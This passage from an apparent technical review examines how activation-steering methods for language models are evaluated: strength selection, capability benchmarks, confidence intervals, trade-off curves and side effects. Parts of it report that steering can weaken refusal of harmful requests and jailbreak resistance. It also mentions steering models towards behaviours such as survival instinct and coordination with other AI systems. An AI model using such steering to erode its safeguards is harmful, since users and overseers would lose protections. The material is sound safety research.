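The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, including hallucination and refusal. At each candidate strength, the researchers measure the average probability of the matching option on every calibration dataset. They then choose the strength that gives the highest value at a fixed quantile of these results. A low quantile favours a strength that works tolerably across the datasets. For example, results of 0.7, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 have a higher bottom quartile than results of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, despite having a lower mean.

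When several strengths are nearly tied, Ding and colleagues prefer one whose neighbours also score well. This is sensible because chance tends to produce isolated peaks. For CAA, the procedure gave a strength of 1 on all four models listed. For ITI and two methods based on principal components, it gave 20 on three models and 2 on the fourth, Gemma-7B.

A single strength used for all behaviours can work badly for a particular one. On hallucination, one of the principal-component methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's probability of the matching option from 0.59 to 0.36. Choosing the strength separately for this behaviour could at least have avoided the loss, because the candidates included zero and a negative strength.

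With the strength fixed, each method faces three tests, which Ding and colleagues call gates.

| Gate | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | Average probability of the matching option at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15; accuracy up by at least 0.05; variance at most 0.020 |
| Capability | Accuracy on general tests down by at most 0.02 |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the probability kept under the most damaging change to the prompt |

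The prompt changes include assigning the model a role, relabelling the options and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The table gives the probability of the matching option for refusal.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with Base64 | Share kept | ITI | ITI with Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
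| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% |

None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. CAA passed the capability gate on all four models, and ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate. Ding and colleagues conclude that good results on ordinary prompts overstate how reliable steering is in practice.

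The evidence supports that conclusion, but the gates need careful interpretation. With Base64, all eight combinations score between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The share of its ordinary score that a method keeps therefore depends almost entirely on how high that score was. CAA passed on Gemma-7B because its ordinary score was the lowest in the table, and a method that worked better would have failed. A model that can't decode Base64 would also score about 0.5 with or without steering, so the unsteered model's score on the encoded questions is needed to tell whether the steering failed or the model couldn't decode the questions.

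A useful vector can also fail the limit on variance. The paper defines this variance in two ways, but its published values are zero for unsteered models, which fits the variance of the change in probability across questions. Suppose steering raises the probability by 0.30 on half the questions and leaves the rest unchanged. The average gain of 0.15 is just high enough to pass, but the vector fails because the variance of 0.0225 is slightly over the limit, even though steering didn't lower the probability on any question. On hallucination, CAA met the other three control requirements on the smaller Llama model but failed on variance.

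Yang and colleagues also use one strength per method in parts of SteerScope, their evaluation suite, but they choose it on the full set of English prompts that they evaluate. They acknowledge that this may make the scores somewhat optimistic. The effect should be small, because most of their steering methods have 14 strengths with 5,000 responses at each, and in the calculation above that inflates a score by only about 0.02. Choosing on the evaluation data does much less harm with one strength per method than with one per concept. They keep the strength fixed when they test other languages and smaller training sets, so chance variation in those results cannot affect the choice.

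### Equal treatment for prompts and fine-tuned models

Like Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues score prompts, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning at a single setting. AxBench uses held-out scoring, so lucky results when choosing a strength don't raise a steering method's final score. Steering methods still benefit from having a strength fitted to each concept, but they also risk a lower score if that strength is chosen badly, a risk prompts avoid.

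A researcher could choose settings for prompting and fine-tuning in the same way. For prompting, the candidates could be 14 prompts for each concept, from mild to insistent. For fine-tuning, they could be versions of the model saved at 14 points during training, or one LoRA model with its added weights scaled up or down.

The opposite approach is not to tune the steering strength. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength of their own methods at 1 in a test of formatting instructions, where a competing method calculates its own strength from each prompt.

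In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose learning rates, training lengths and other settings for each trained method, including fine-tuning, on 10 concepts, which overlap with the 500 in the main test. For methods that can also detect concepts, they chose the settings that detected concepts best, to save computing time. Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering, so methods such as the supervised steering vector might have scored higher with settings chosen for steering.

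The unequal treatment doesn't undermine AxBench's main result, because prompting ranked first without any selection, and choosing well among several prompts could only extend its lead. A claim that steering narrowly beats prompting is less secure if the steering method was tried at 14 strengths for each concept and the prompt in only one wording, since a better wording could close the gap.

### How certain the final score is

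Even with a fair selection rule, a method's score would differ if the researchers repeated the study. Wu and colleagues publish their average steering scores without intervals. Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate 95% intervals for their curves. To imitate a new sample of concepts, they draw as many concepts as they tested, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the result for each of 5,000 draws and take the middle 95% as the interval. Each draw uses the same concepts at every strength, so a draw of easy concepts doesn't create a false difference between two strengths.

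Resampling whole concepts is the right approach because responses about one concept tend to succeed or fail together, so treating 5,000 responses as independent would make the interval too narrow. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of concepts. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts, the 95% interval is about ±0.04 with 500 concepts but ±0.22 with 20. In AxBench, full fine-tuning averaged 0.68 on the smaller Gemma model and LoReFT averaged 0.71, but the full fine-tuning score comes from only 20 concepts, so their order is uncertain.

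Yang and colleagues caution that their intervals don't cover differences between training runs or additional uncertainty from generation and judging. This omission matters mainly for errors that many concepts share. The bootstrap intervals already reflect chance variation in single responses, because it differs from concept to concept. But HyperSteer and FLAS, two of the methods in SteerScope, each train one network that produces the interventions for all concepts, so a lucky training run could raise a method's scores on all of them together. Resampling the concepts would not reveal this, nor would it reveal a judge that systematically favours one method.

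Researchers have to repeat the relevant step to measure these errors, for instance by retraining the shared network with new random seeds or by using a second judge. Yang and colleagues measure the effect of the choice of training data by training each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept and reporting how much its improvement over the unsteered model varies. They have the model always pick its most probable token so that random sampling doesn't add to this variation.

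Comparing many methods also brings back the selection problem, because the best of 12 methods, like the best of 14 strengths, probably owes some of its score to luck. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tests each of its steering conditions on 150 questions and applies the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of comparisons grows.

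## Measuring whether the steered model keeps its other abilities

A response can get full marks for concept, relevance and fluency and still be wrong, like the earlier advice to iron a wine stain on the highest heat. To detect such errors, researchers give the steered model questions with known answers. Coherence ratings are a poor substitute for this test. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the coherence of models' written answers to exam questions with whether the final answers were right, and found a correlation of only about 0.30. Answers with the lowest coherence rating were right 30 to 35% of the time and those with the highest 70 to 90%, so incoherence is a warning sign, but a coherent answer can still be wrong.

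### Running a benchmark with steering on

A capability test is an ordinary benchmark that researchers run twice, once with steering off and once with it on at the strength being evaluated. The difference between the two scores measures the side effect of steering. The questions are unrelated to the target concept, so a model steered towards sailing might answer questions about chemistry or law. Both runs should use the same questions, so that a harder set in the steered run isn't mistaken for damage from steering.

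Researchers usually count an MMLU question as correct if the model gives the right answer letter a higher probability than the other three. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model must choose the ending that best continues a description. Raj compares the endings by their average log-probability per token, because a sum would penalise longer endings.

Other tests require the model to write a response. For MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For IFEval, a program checks whether the response meets explicit requirements, such as a minimum length. Yang and colleagues allow up to 1,024 tokens per response in both tests. Generating responses this long takes a lot of compute, so they run these tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts, but run MMLU on all 500.

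Steering can do more harm to written answers, because it acts on every token and an early mistake carries through to the end. If steering lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points on one-step questions, but from 90% to 74% on ten-step problems.

A benchmark can detect damage only if the unsteered model does reasonably well on it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The model scored zero with and without steering, mostly because it ignored the required answer format. A score of zero can't fall, so the researchers also graded the answers more leniently, and again found similar results with and without steering. On MMLU, the same model scored 29% without steering, and guessing would give 25%, so its nearly unchanged score under steering is weak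 evidence that it kept its knowledge.

### The case against multiple choice, and for it

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* objects to MMLU as a check on steering because recognising facts has little to do with the usual aims of steering, such as a new style or persona. It also objects that a multiple-choice test can't detect changes in the text a model writes.

The first objection is less serious than it sounds, since a test for side effects should cover abilities that steering isn't meant to change. The second is harder to answer, because a model that starts repeating itself after ten words may still assign the highest probability to the correct letter on a multiple-choice question.

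Multiple-choice tests take very little computation per question, their results don't depend on a judge, and other studies report scores on the same benchmarks. They are therefore useful for searching through many steering strengths, as long as researchers then use written tests to check the strengths they choose.

### A budget for capability loss

In a November 2026 study, Raj used capability tests to choose the steering strength. The study applied CAA to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term rewards and coordination with other AI systems. This gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

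For each behaviour in each model, Raj first chose a layer by its effect on multiple-choice behaviour questions. The strength $\alpha$ could then be zero or one of four values up to 2 in the intended direction. Raj chose the one that solves

$$\max_{\alpha}\; G(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{k}\, \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; -\varepsilon$$

Here $G$ is the behaviour change in the intended direction, and $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. The benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (science questions). $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Because the limit applies to the lower end, a setting passes only if the data make a loss greater than $\varepsilon$ unlikely on every benchmark.

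The table gives an invented example. The benchmark columns show the lower ends of the confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Strength | Behaviour change | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Smallest budget it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.11 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.4 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | −3.6 | −2.1 | −4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −6.2 | −3.8 | −7.0 | None |

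With a budget of 3 points, strengths of 0.5 and 1 are both acceptable, and the rule picks 1 because it changes the behaviour more. If even 0.5 had exceeded the budget, the rule would have picked 0, which leaves the model unsteered.

### Testing the chosen settings on new questions

Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour change was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks still met the budget.

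| Budget | Combinations left unsteered | Nonzero settings | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude combinations where the rule resulted in no steering. With the 1-point budget, the rule produced a surviving setting for only 16% of all 56 combinations.

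At the tightest budget, the behaviour change held up for 23 of the 24 settings, but only nine met the capability limit on the benchmarks again. Across all budgets, the average behaviour change was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the ones used for selection (0.125).

The other 15 settings did not necessarily harm the models. Suppose steering turns 2% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Its true accuracy is unchanged, but with 1,500 questions the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends down to about −1 point. A harmless setting that changes more answers than this will often fail the 1-point budget. With a 3-point budget, about 35% of the answers could change in the same balanced way before the interval reached the limit. Raj acknowledges that wide intervals may explain part of the low survival rate.

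The benchmark that came closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models. A limit based on MMLU alone would therefore have allowed settings that harmed common-sense reasoning.

Raj also checked whether the behaviour changes depended on the learned directions, by comparing them with three kinds of control vector: the random vectors of equal length described earlier, vectors computed from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, and random vectors matched to the steering vector by KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Raj tested 20 directions of each kind for each of the 109 distinct nonzero settings, and no kind had an average effect above 0.014 in any model. The learned directions are therefore responsible for the behaviour changes. But this comparison measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether random vectors would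 have lowered benchmark scores as much.

### Abilities outside the budget

The limit protects only the abilities it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two benchmarks that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by an average of 6.63%. Stronger steering tended to do more damage on both.

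The decrease on GSM8K was statistically clear for only 14 of the 56 settings, but the test used 64 questions. If steering changed the result on 20% of them, the confidence interval for a single setting would extend about 11 points either way, so the test could miss a large loss. The average over all settings is more certain, although every setting was tested on the same 64 questions.

GSM8K differs from the protected benchmarks in both subject and format, since the model has to do mathematics and write out its solution. The fall in its GSM8K score could therefore mean that steering damages mathematical ability in particular or written reasoning in general. Asking the same questions in both formats would help separate these explanations.

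Under two of the settings for Llama 3.1, some free-form answers also hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. This happened on seven of 24 prompts when Raj steered away from refusal, and on five of 24 when steering towards hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point budget during selection, but a multiple-choice test can't detect this problem.

### Exam questions with written reasoning

Sprejer and colleagues combined the two formats by having models write out their reasoning before choosing an option. They used 171 MMLU questions, three from each of its 57 subjects. A program checked the final answer, and GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning for coherence and for the target behaviour, so all three scores came from the same response.

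Researchers tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for steering models with sparse autoencoder features. The user describes a behaviour in words, such as being funny. The tool generates examples with and without it, finds features that distinguish them and calculates a value for each feature. The researchers used 14 such descriptions with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
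|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. Prompting did no measurable harm, but it also barely changed the behaviour, especially on the larger model. The study therefore doesn't show how much harm a prompt would do if it changed the behaviour as much as Auto Steer did.

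The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. On the smaller model, accuracy was 61% when Auto Steer made answers more persuasive but 32% when it made them funnier. It was 25% for an educational and accessible style, no better than guessing.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from formatting. The models had to mark their final answer with a tag, and an answer without one counted as wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 steered answers have no tag and 46 of the other 70 are right. Accuracy is then 46% overall but 66% among the answers with a tag. Both failures hurt users, but only wrong answers with a tag suggest lost knowledge or reasoning, so reporting missing tags separately would help. Sprejer and colleagues found that answers without a tag were often incoherent, so counting them as wrong also inflates the correlation between coherence and accuracy.

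They tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so gentler steering might have done less damage.

### Safety behaviours as side effects

Steering can also change how a model responds to harmful requests, which knowledge and mathematics tests don't measure. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) use 18 datasets to cover nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgment. They steer models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measure the effects on the other areas.

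The refusal test gives the model clearly harmful requests and uses the classifier LlamaGuard-4 to label its replies. The attack success rate is the share of requests with which the model complies. It was below 5% for the unsteered models, so the test can easily detect weaker refusal but has little room to detect stronger refusal. The test also can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests, so Yang and colleagues count those refusals separately.

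Siu and colleagues measure success on the target as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.80 counts as 0.50. They combine the side effects into a score called entanglement:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target area, and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 7.1 points. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes an improvement raise entanglement as much as an equal loss. Readers therefore need the change on each dataset to know whether steering made the model better or worse.

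Reasoning hardly changed in this study, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. Moral and political judgments and social behaviour, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, changed most. Someone who tested only reasoning would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, one form of steering against hallucination also made the model comply with some harmful requests.

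These results depend on a filter that limits steering strength by discarding any setting that changes the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without the filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter may partly explain why reasoning survived so much better here than under Auto Steer.

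Goyal and Daumé, of the University of Maryland, focus on behaviours closely related to the target. They steer models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Their framework divides the side effects into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability.
- Control specificity means that it still refuses requests that really are harmful.
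- Robust specificity means that it still refuses them after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

For each test, the researchers subtract the unsteered score from the steered one. They measure safety as one minus a harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard 2, and they also count how many replies lack a typical refusal phrase. Nonsense text is harmless, so it scores as safe, but it also counts as a non-refusal because it contains no refusal phrase. The table shows results for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Partial orthogonalisation is designed to leave genuine refusals alone, and for the other two methods the researchers added examples of proper refusals to the training data.

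| | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Change with difference in means | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Change with classifier weights | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Change with partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

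Safety with jailbreaks fell for all five methods on all four models, by 0.05 to 0.30. The researchers had chosen each steering strength to balance accepting harmless requests with refusing harmful ones, but had not used jailbreaks to choose it. As with GSM8K in Raj's study, the largest losses were on a test that was not used in the selection.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a jailbreak moves the activations for a harmful request towards the region that harmless requests occupy. This may explain why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer jailbroken ones.

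Refusal needs testing even when it has no obvious connection to the target behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the effect of steering on jailbreak success rates ranged from a 50% decrease to a 57% increase, depending on the target behaviour. The paper attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that represent refusal.

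## Comparing whole trade-off curves

Judge ratings and capability tests usually measure a steering method at one strength. Success and damage both change with strength, so the result can depend as much on the strength chosen as on the method. A trade-off curve avoids this by plotting success against damage at every strength tested.

### Building and reading a curve

To build a curve, researchers run a method at several strengths and compute two averages at each, one for success, such as the concept score, and one for something steering can harm, such as fluency. They plot one average against the other, with one point per strength, and join the points in order of strength. Strength is on neither axis, so the plot can compare methods whose strengths have different units.

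The table gives invented results for two methods, both rated from 0 to 2.

| Strength | A: concept | A: fluency | B: concept | B: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Method A dominates method B at a strength of 2, but B dominates A at a strength of 3. A study that ran both methods at only one of these strengths would report a clear winner, but which method won would depend on the strength used.

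Neither A at 2 nor B at 3 dominates the other, because B expresses the concept more clearly and A is more fluent. The two curves cross near a concept score of 0.97 and a fluency of 1.46. Below that concept score, A is more fluent than B at the same concept score, and above it B is more fluent. A is therefore the better choice for a mild effect and B for a strong one.

A's last step makes both scores worse, so its curve bends back towards the origin. Heyman and Vandeputte found such bends in some of their curves for personality traits. No user would choose a strength on the part of the curve that bends back, and Yang and colleagues end the curves in their main plots at the highest concept score.

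### Reducing a curve to a number

Ranking methods requires reducing each curve to one number, and there are several ways to do this. The table compares A and B using three of them, with straight lines connecting the tested points.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score at a fluency of 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Concept score at a fluency of 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Fluency at a concept score of 0.8 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
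| Fluency at a concept score of 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Average fluency for concept scores from 0 to 1.2 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Average fluency for concept scores from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.38 | 1.45 |

Success at a fixed quality level works like Raj's capability budgets. Quality at a fixed success level suits a user who needs a certain amount of the concept. The averages in the last two rows are the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. An area uses the whole curve, but it gives the same weight to levels that nobody needs, and which method wins can depend on the range. Computing the area also requires a rule for levels that one method never reaches. For example, if the range extended to 1.5 and A were assigned zero fluency beyond 1.2, B would win by 2.28 to 2.00.

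Reporting success at several minimum quality levels shows more of the curve. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this for personality traits, with minimum fluency and relevance scores from 50 to 90 out of 100. As the minimum rose from 50 to 85, the average gain over the unsteered model fell from 37% to 29% for the paper's own method and from 28% to 20% for a method based on principal components. Linear AcT's gain fell only from 26% to 24%, so allowing less fluent and relevant text helps it little. It trails the principal-component method at minimums up to 70 and leads it from 75 to 90.

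A prompt has no strength setting to turn down, so it can miss the required quality. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B to write seven kinds of discussion question, such as those about causes or alternatives. A judge classified each question and rated its fluency and format from 0 to 5. Morise reported the best success rate among settings with an average format score of at least 4.5. The prompt's format score was only 4.08 on two of the seven kinds. For questions about evidence, the prompt succeeded 54.5% of the time, while steering succeeded 85% of the time with a format score of 4.72, so steering was better on both measures.

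On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt met the required score of 4.9 on all seven kinds, and the best steering result beat the prompt on five. But the best steering result was picked from runs with 17 strengths and two values of another setting at each of two layers, while the prompt had one wording.

### Matching coherence with a binary search

A fixed grid of strengths rarely includes one that gives exactly the required quality. In their May 2026 study, Heyman and Vandeputte search for it. Their own methods, called prompt steering replacement (PSR), imitate a prompt by steering some tokens more strongly than others:

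$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; u \cdot h + b)\,w$$

The learned parameters $u$ and $b$ determine how much of the vector $w$ to add, based on each activation $h$. S-PSR steers at one layer and A-PSR at every layer. To train them, the researchers generate responses with a prompt, keep the coherent ones that show the target trait, and fit the steered activations to the prompted ones.

The search for the steering strength that gives a target coherence starts with the range 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the average coherence is above the target, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.01 or after a set number of steps. Each test uses 200 responses per trait, 10 for each of 20 questions.

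For example, with a target of 80, the search might test strengths of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875 and 1.5625 and find coherence scores of 20, 55, 84, 70 and 76. The closest scores on either side of the target are 84 and 76. If the trait scores there are 60 and 72, the trait score at a coherence of 80 is estimated as

$$60 + \frac{84 - 80}{84 - 76}\,(72 - 60) = 66$$

The procedure assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. If coherence doesn't, the search can discard the half of the range that contains the better setting. The strengths compared in the last steps are also so close that most of the difference in coherence may be due to chance.

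The researchers report trait scores at a coherence of 80 and at the average coherence of prompted responses. The table gives their averages for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, at 80 | At prompt's coherence | Llama-3.1-8B, at 80 | At prompt's coherence | Qwen2.5-7B, at 80 | At prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 | 28.9 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
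| Vector trained on responses, one layer | 72.5 | 42.9 | 88.4 | 44.0 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| S-PSR | 91.1 | 66.8 | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 98.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | – | 91.5 | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

Every steering method scores lower at the prompt's coherence than at a coherence of 80, so the prompted responses must have scored above 80. On Qwen, difference in means beats the trained vector at 80 but trails it by 17 points at the prompt's stricter level. The two methods steer different tokens in the table, but their order also reverses when the trained vector steers the same tokens as difference in means.

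The coherence level also affects how well the test separates methods. At a coherence of 80, both all-layer methods score between 96 and 99 on every model, which leaves little room for a difference. At the prompt's coherence, their scores range from 84 to 96.

A-PSR scores higher than the prompt at equal coherence on all three models. The lead is 12.3 points on Qwen but only 1.0 and 0.7 on the Llama models, and the two smaller leads could easily be due to chance. Heyman and Vandeputte also report that S-PSR at a coherence of 80 scores higher than the prompt on Qwen and the larger Llama model. That comparison gives S-PSR an advantage, because the prompted text was more coherent. At the prompt's coherence, S-PSR scores 11 to 25 points lower than the prompt on all three models.

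### SteerScope's eleven side effects

Two methods matched on coherence could still differ in other kinds of damage, such as lost accuracy or safety. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, puts many side effects on one axis.

The comparison covers 23 methods on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Eight methods take a direction from activations or sparse autoencoder features without training an intervention, and nine train an intervention for each concept. Two use one network to produce interventions for all concepts. The remaining four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA, and full fine-tuning. As a control, the researchers also steer with a vector from randomly divided examples.

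The success measure is the concept score, and the cost comes from eleven side-effect measures.

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Quality of the response | Instruction relevance, fluency |
| Capabilities | MMLU (knowledge), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH, IFEval |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA |
| Social bias | BBQ where the context leaves the answer open, BBQ where the context settles it |
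| Refusal | Compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones |

To make the measures comparable, the researchers convert each change into a normalised degradation. For measure $j$ at strength $\alpha$,

$$d_j(\alpha) = \begin{cases}\big(x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)\big)/s_j & \text{if higher is better}\\[2pt] \big(x_j(\alpha) - x_j(0)\big)/s_j & \text{if lower is better}\end{cases}$$

where $x_j$ is the score and $s_j$ is the length of its scale, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. They average this over concepts and then take the plain average of the eleven results:

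$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j(\alpha)$$

Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 and MMLU accuracy from 0.60 to 0.54. Suppose it also raises compliance with harmful requests from 0.04 to 0.14 and lowers refusal of harmless requests from 0.20 to 0.12. The degradations are then 0.20, 0.06, 0.10 and −0.08, which sum to 0.28. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.28/11, or about 0.025.

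The example shows two weaknesses of the composite. First, improvements cancel losses, so a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can look almost unharmed. Second, dividing by the length of the scale ignores how far a score can fall. A model that drops from 0.55 on MMLU to guessing loses only 0.30, while one that drops from perfect fluency to gibberish loses 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that floors like the guessing level hide some of the damage to the smaller model.

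For methods with adjustable strength, composite side effects generally grew with the concept score. Methods that train an intervention usually had better trade-off curves than those that don't. At some low strengths, steering improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, the gains in MMLU accuracy disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so these gains depend on the concept and aren't a general benefit of small disturbances.

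A-PSR beat the prompt on both the concept score and the overall steering score. At its best overall strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, both larger than the prompt's. No activation method had a higher concept score than the prompt without larger composite side effects.

The ratings that AxBench uses do not capture most of the degradation A-PSR causes. On 50 text concepts with the larger model, A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.20 points and fluency by 0.10. If the losses are similar on the full set, they make up about a ninth of the total degradation that goes into the composite score of 0.12.

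A-PSR's lead on the overall score also depends on how much training data it has. With all 144 examples per concept, it improved the score on the larger model by 1.18 points, compared with 1.03 for the prompt, which needs no training data. In a separate test with 24 examples, it improved the score by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the prompt. A trade-off curve therefore describes a method with a particular amount of training data.

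### Changing the weights

Equal weights may not suit every user. Someone building a maths tutor, for example, may care far more about MATH than about BBQ. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights from each of three Dirichlet distributions, which produce positive weights that add up to 1. For each set, they recalculated every composite and counted the prompt as undominated if no other method, at any strength, had both a higher concept score and a lower composite than the prompt.

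| How the weights vary | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result doesn't depend on exactly equal weights. In the last row, the weights are on average about as concentrated as equal weights on three of the eleven measures. The competitors include the fixed prompt and the fine-tuned models, so the shares would be at least as high if only activation steering methods were compared.

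But the percentages are shares of random weights, so the 92% in the last row doesn't mean that the prompt is the right choice for 92% of users. That row may still be the most relevant one, because many applications depend on a few abilities.

### What an undominated prompt proves

It is easy for a method to be undominated. Suppose a prompt has a concept gain of 1.0 and a composite of 0.03, and a steering method has a gain of 1.3 and a composite of 0.12. Neither dominates the other, because the steering method has a higher gain but a worse composite. The unsteered model, with zero on both, is also undominated.

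The prompt can't dominate A-PSR under any choice of weights, because the weights change only the composite and the prompt would still have the lower concept score. The reweighting test can therefore show at most that A-PSR isn't better than the prompt in every respect. A user who needs a concept gain of 1.3 still has good reason to choose A-PSR and accept the damage.

The test also checks only the strengths that the researchers ran. For example, another method might have a gain of 0.9 with a composite of 0.010 at one strength, and a gain of 1.2 with a composite of 0.050 at the next. Neither point dominates the prompt, but on the line between them, a gain of 1.0 corresponds to a composite of about 0.023, below the prompt's 0.03, so an intermediate strength would probably beat the prompt. The test is most likely to miss such a strength when a method has few settings, as with FLAS, which had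 only five. A search like Heyman and Vandeputte's would settle the question by testing steering at the prompt's concept score.

Dominance also depends on which measures are included. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-2B followed 68.7% of the instructions with a coherence of 90.6 when steered with a version of A-PSR. With the prompt, it followed 66.8% with a coherence of 88.6, so A-PSR dominated the prompt on those two measures. If the prompt scored higher on any added measure, A-PSR would no longer dominate it. Combining measures into a composite score can keep the comparison to two axes, but the result then depends on how the measures are weighted.

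### Prompts of graded intensity

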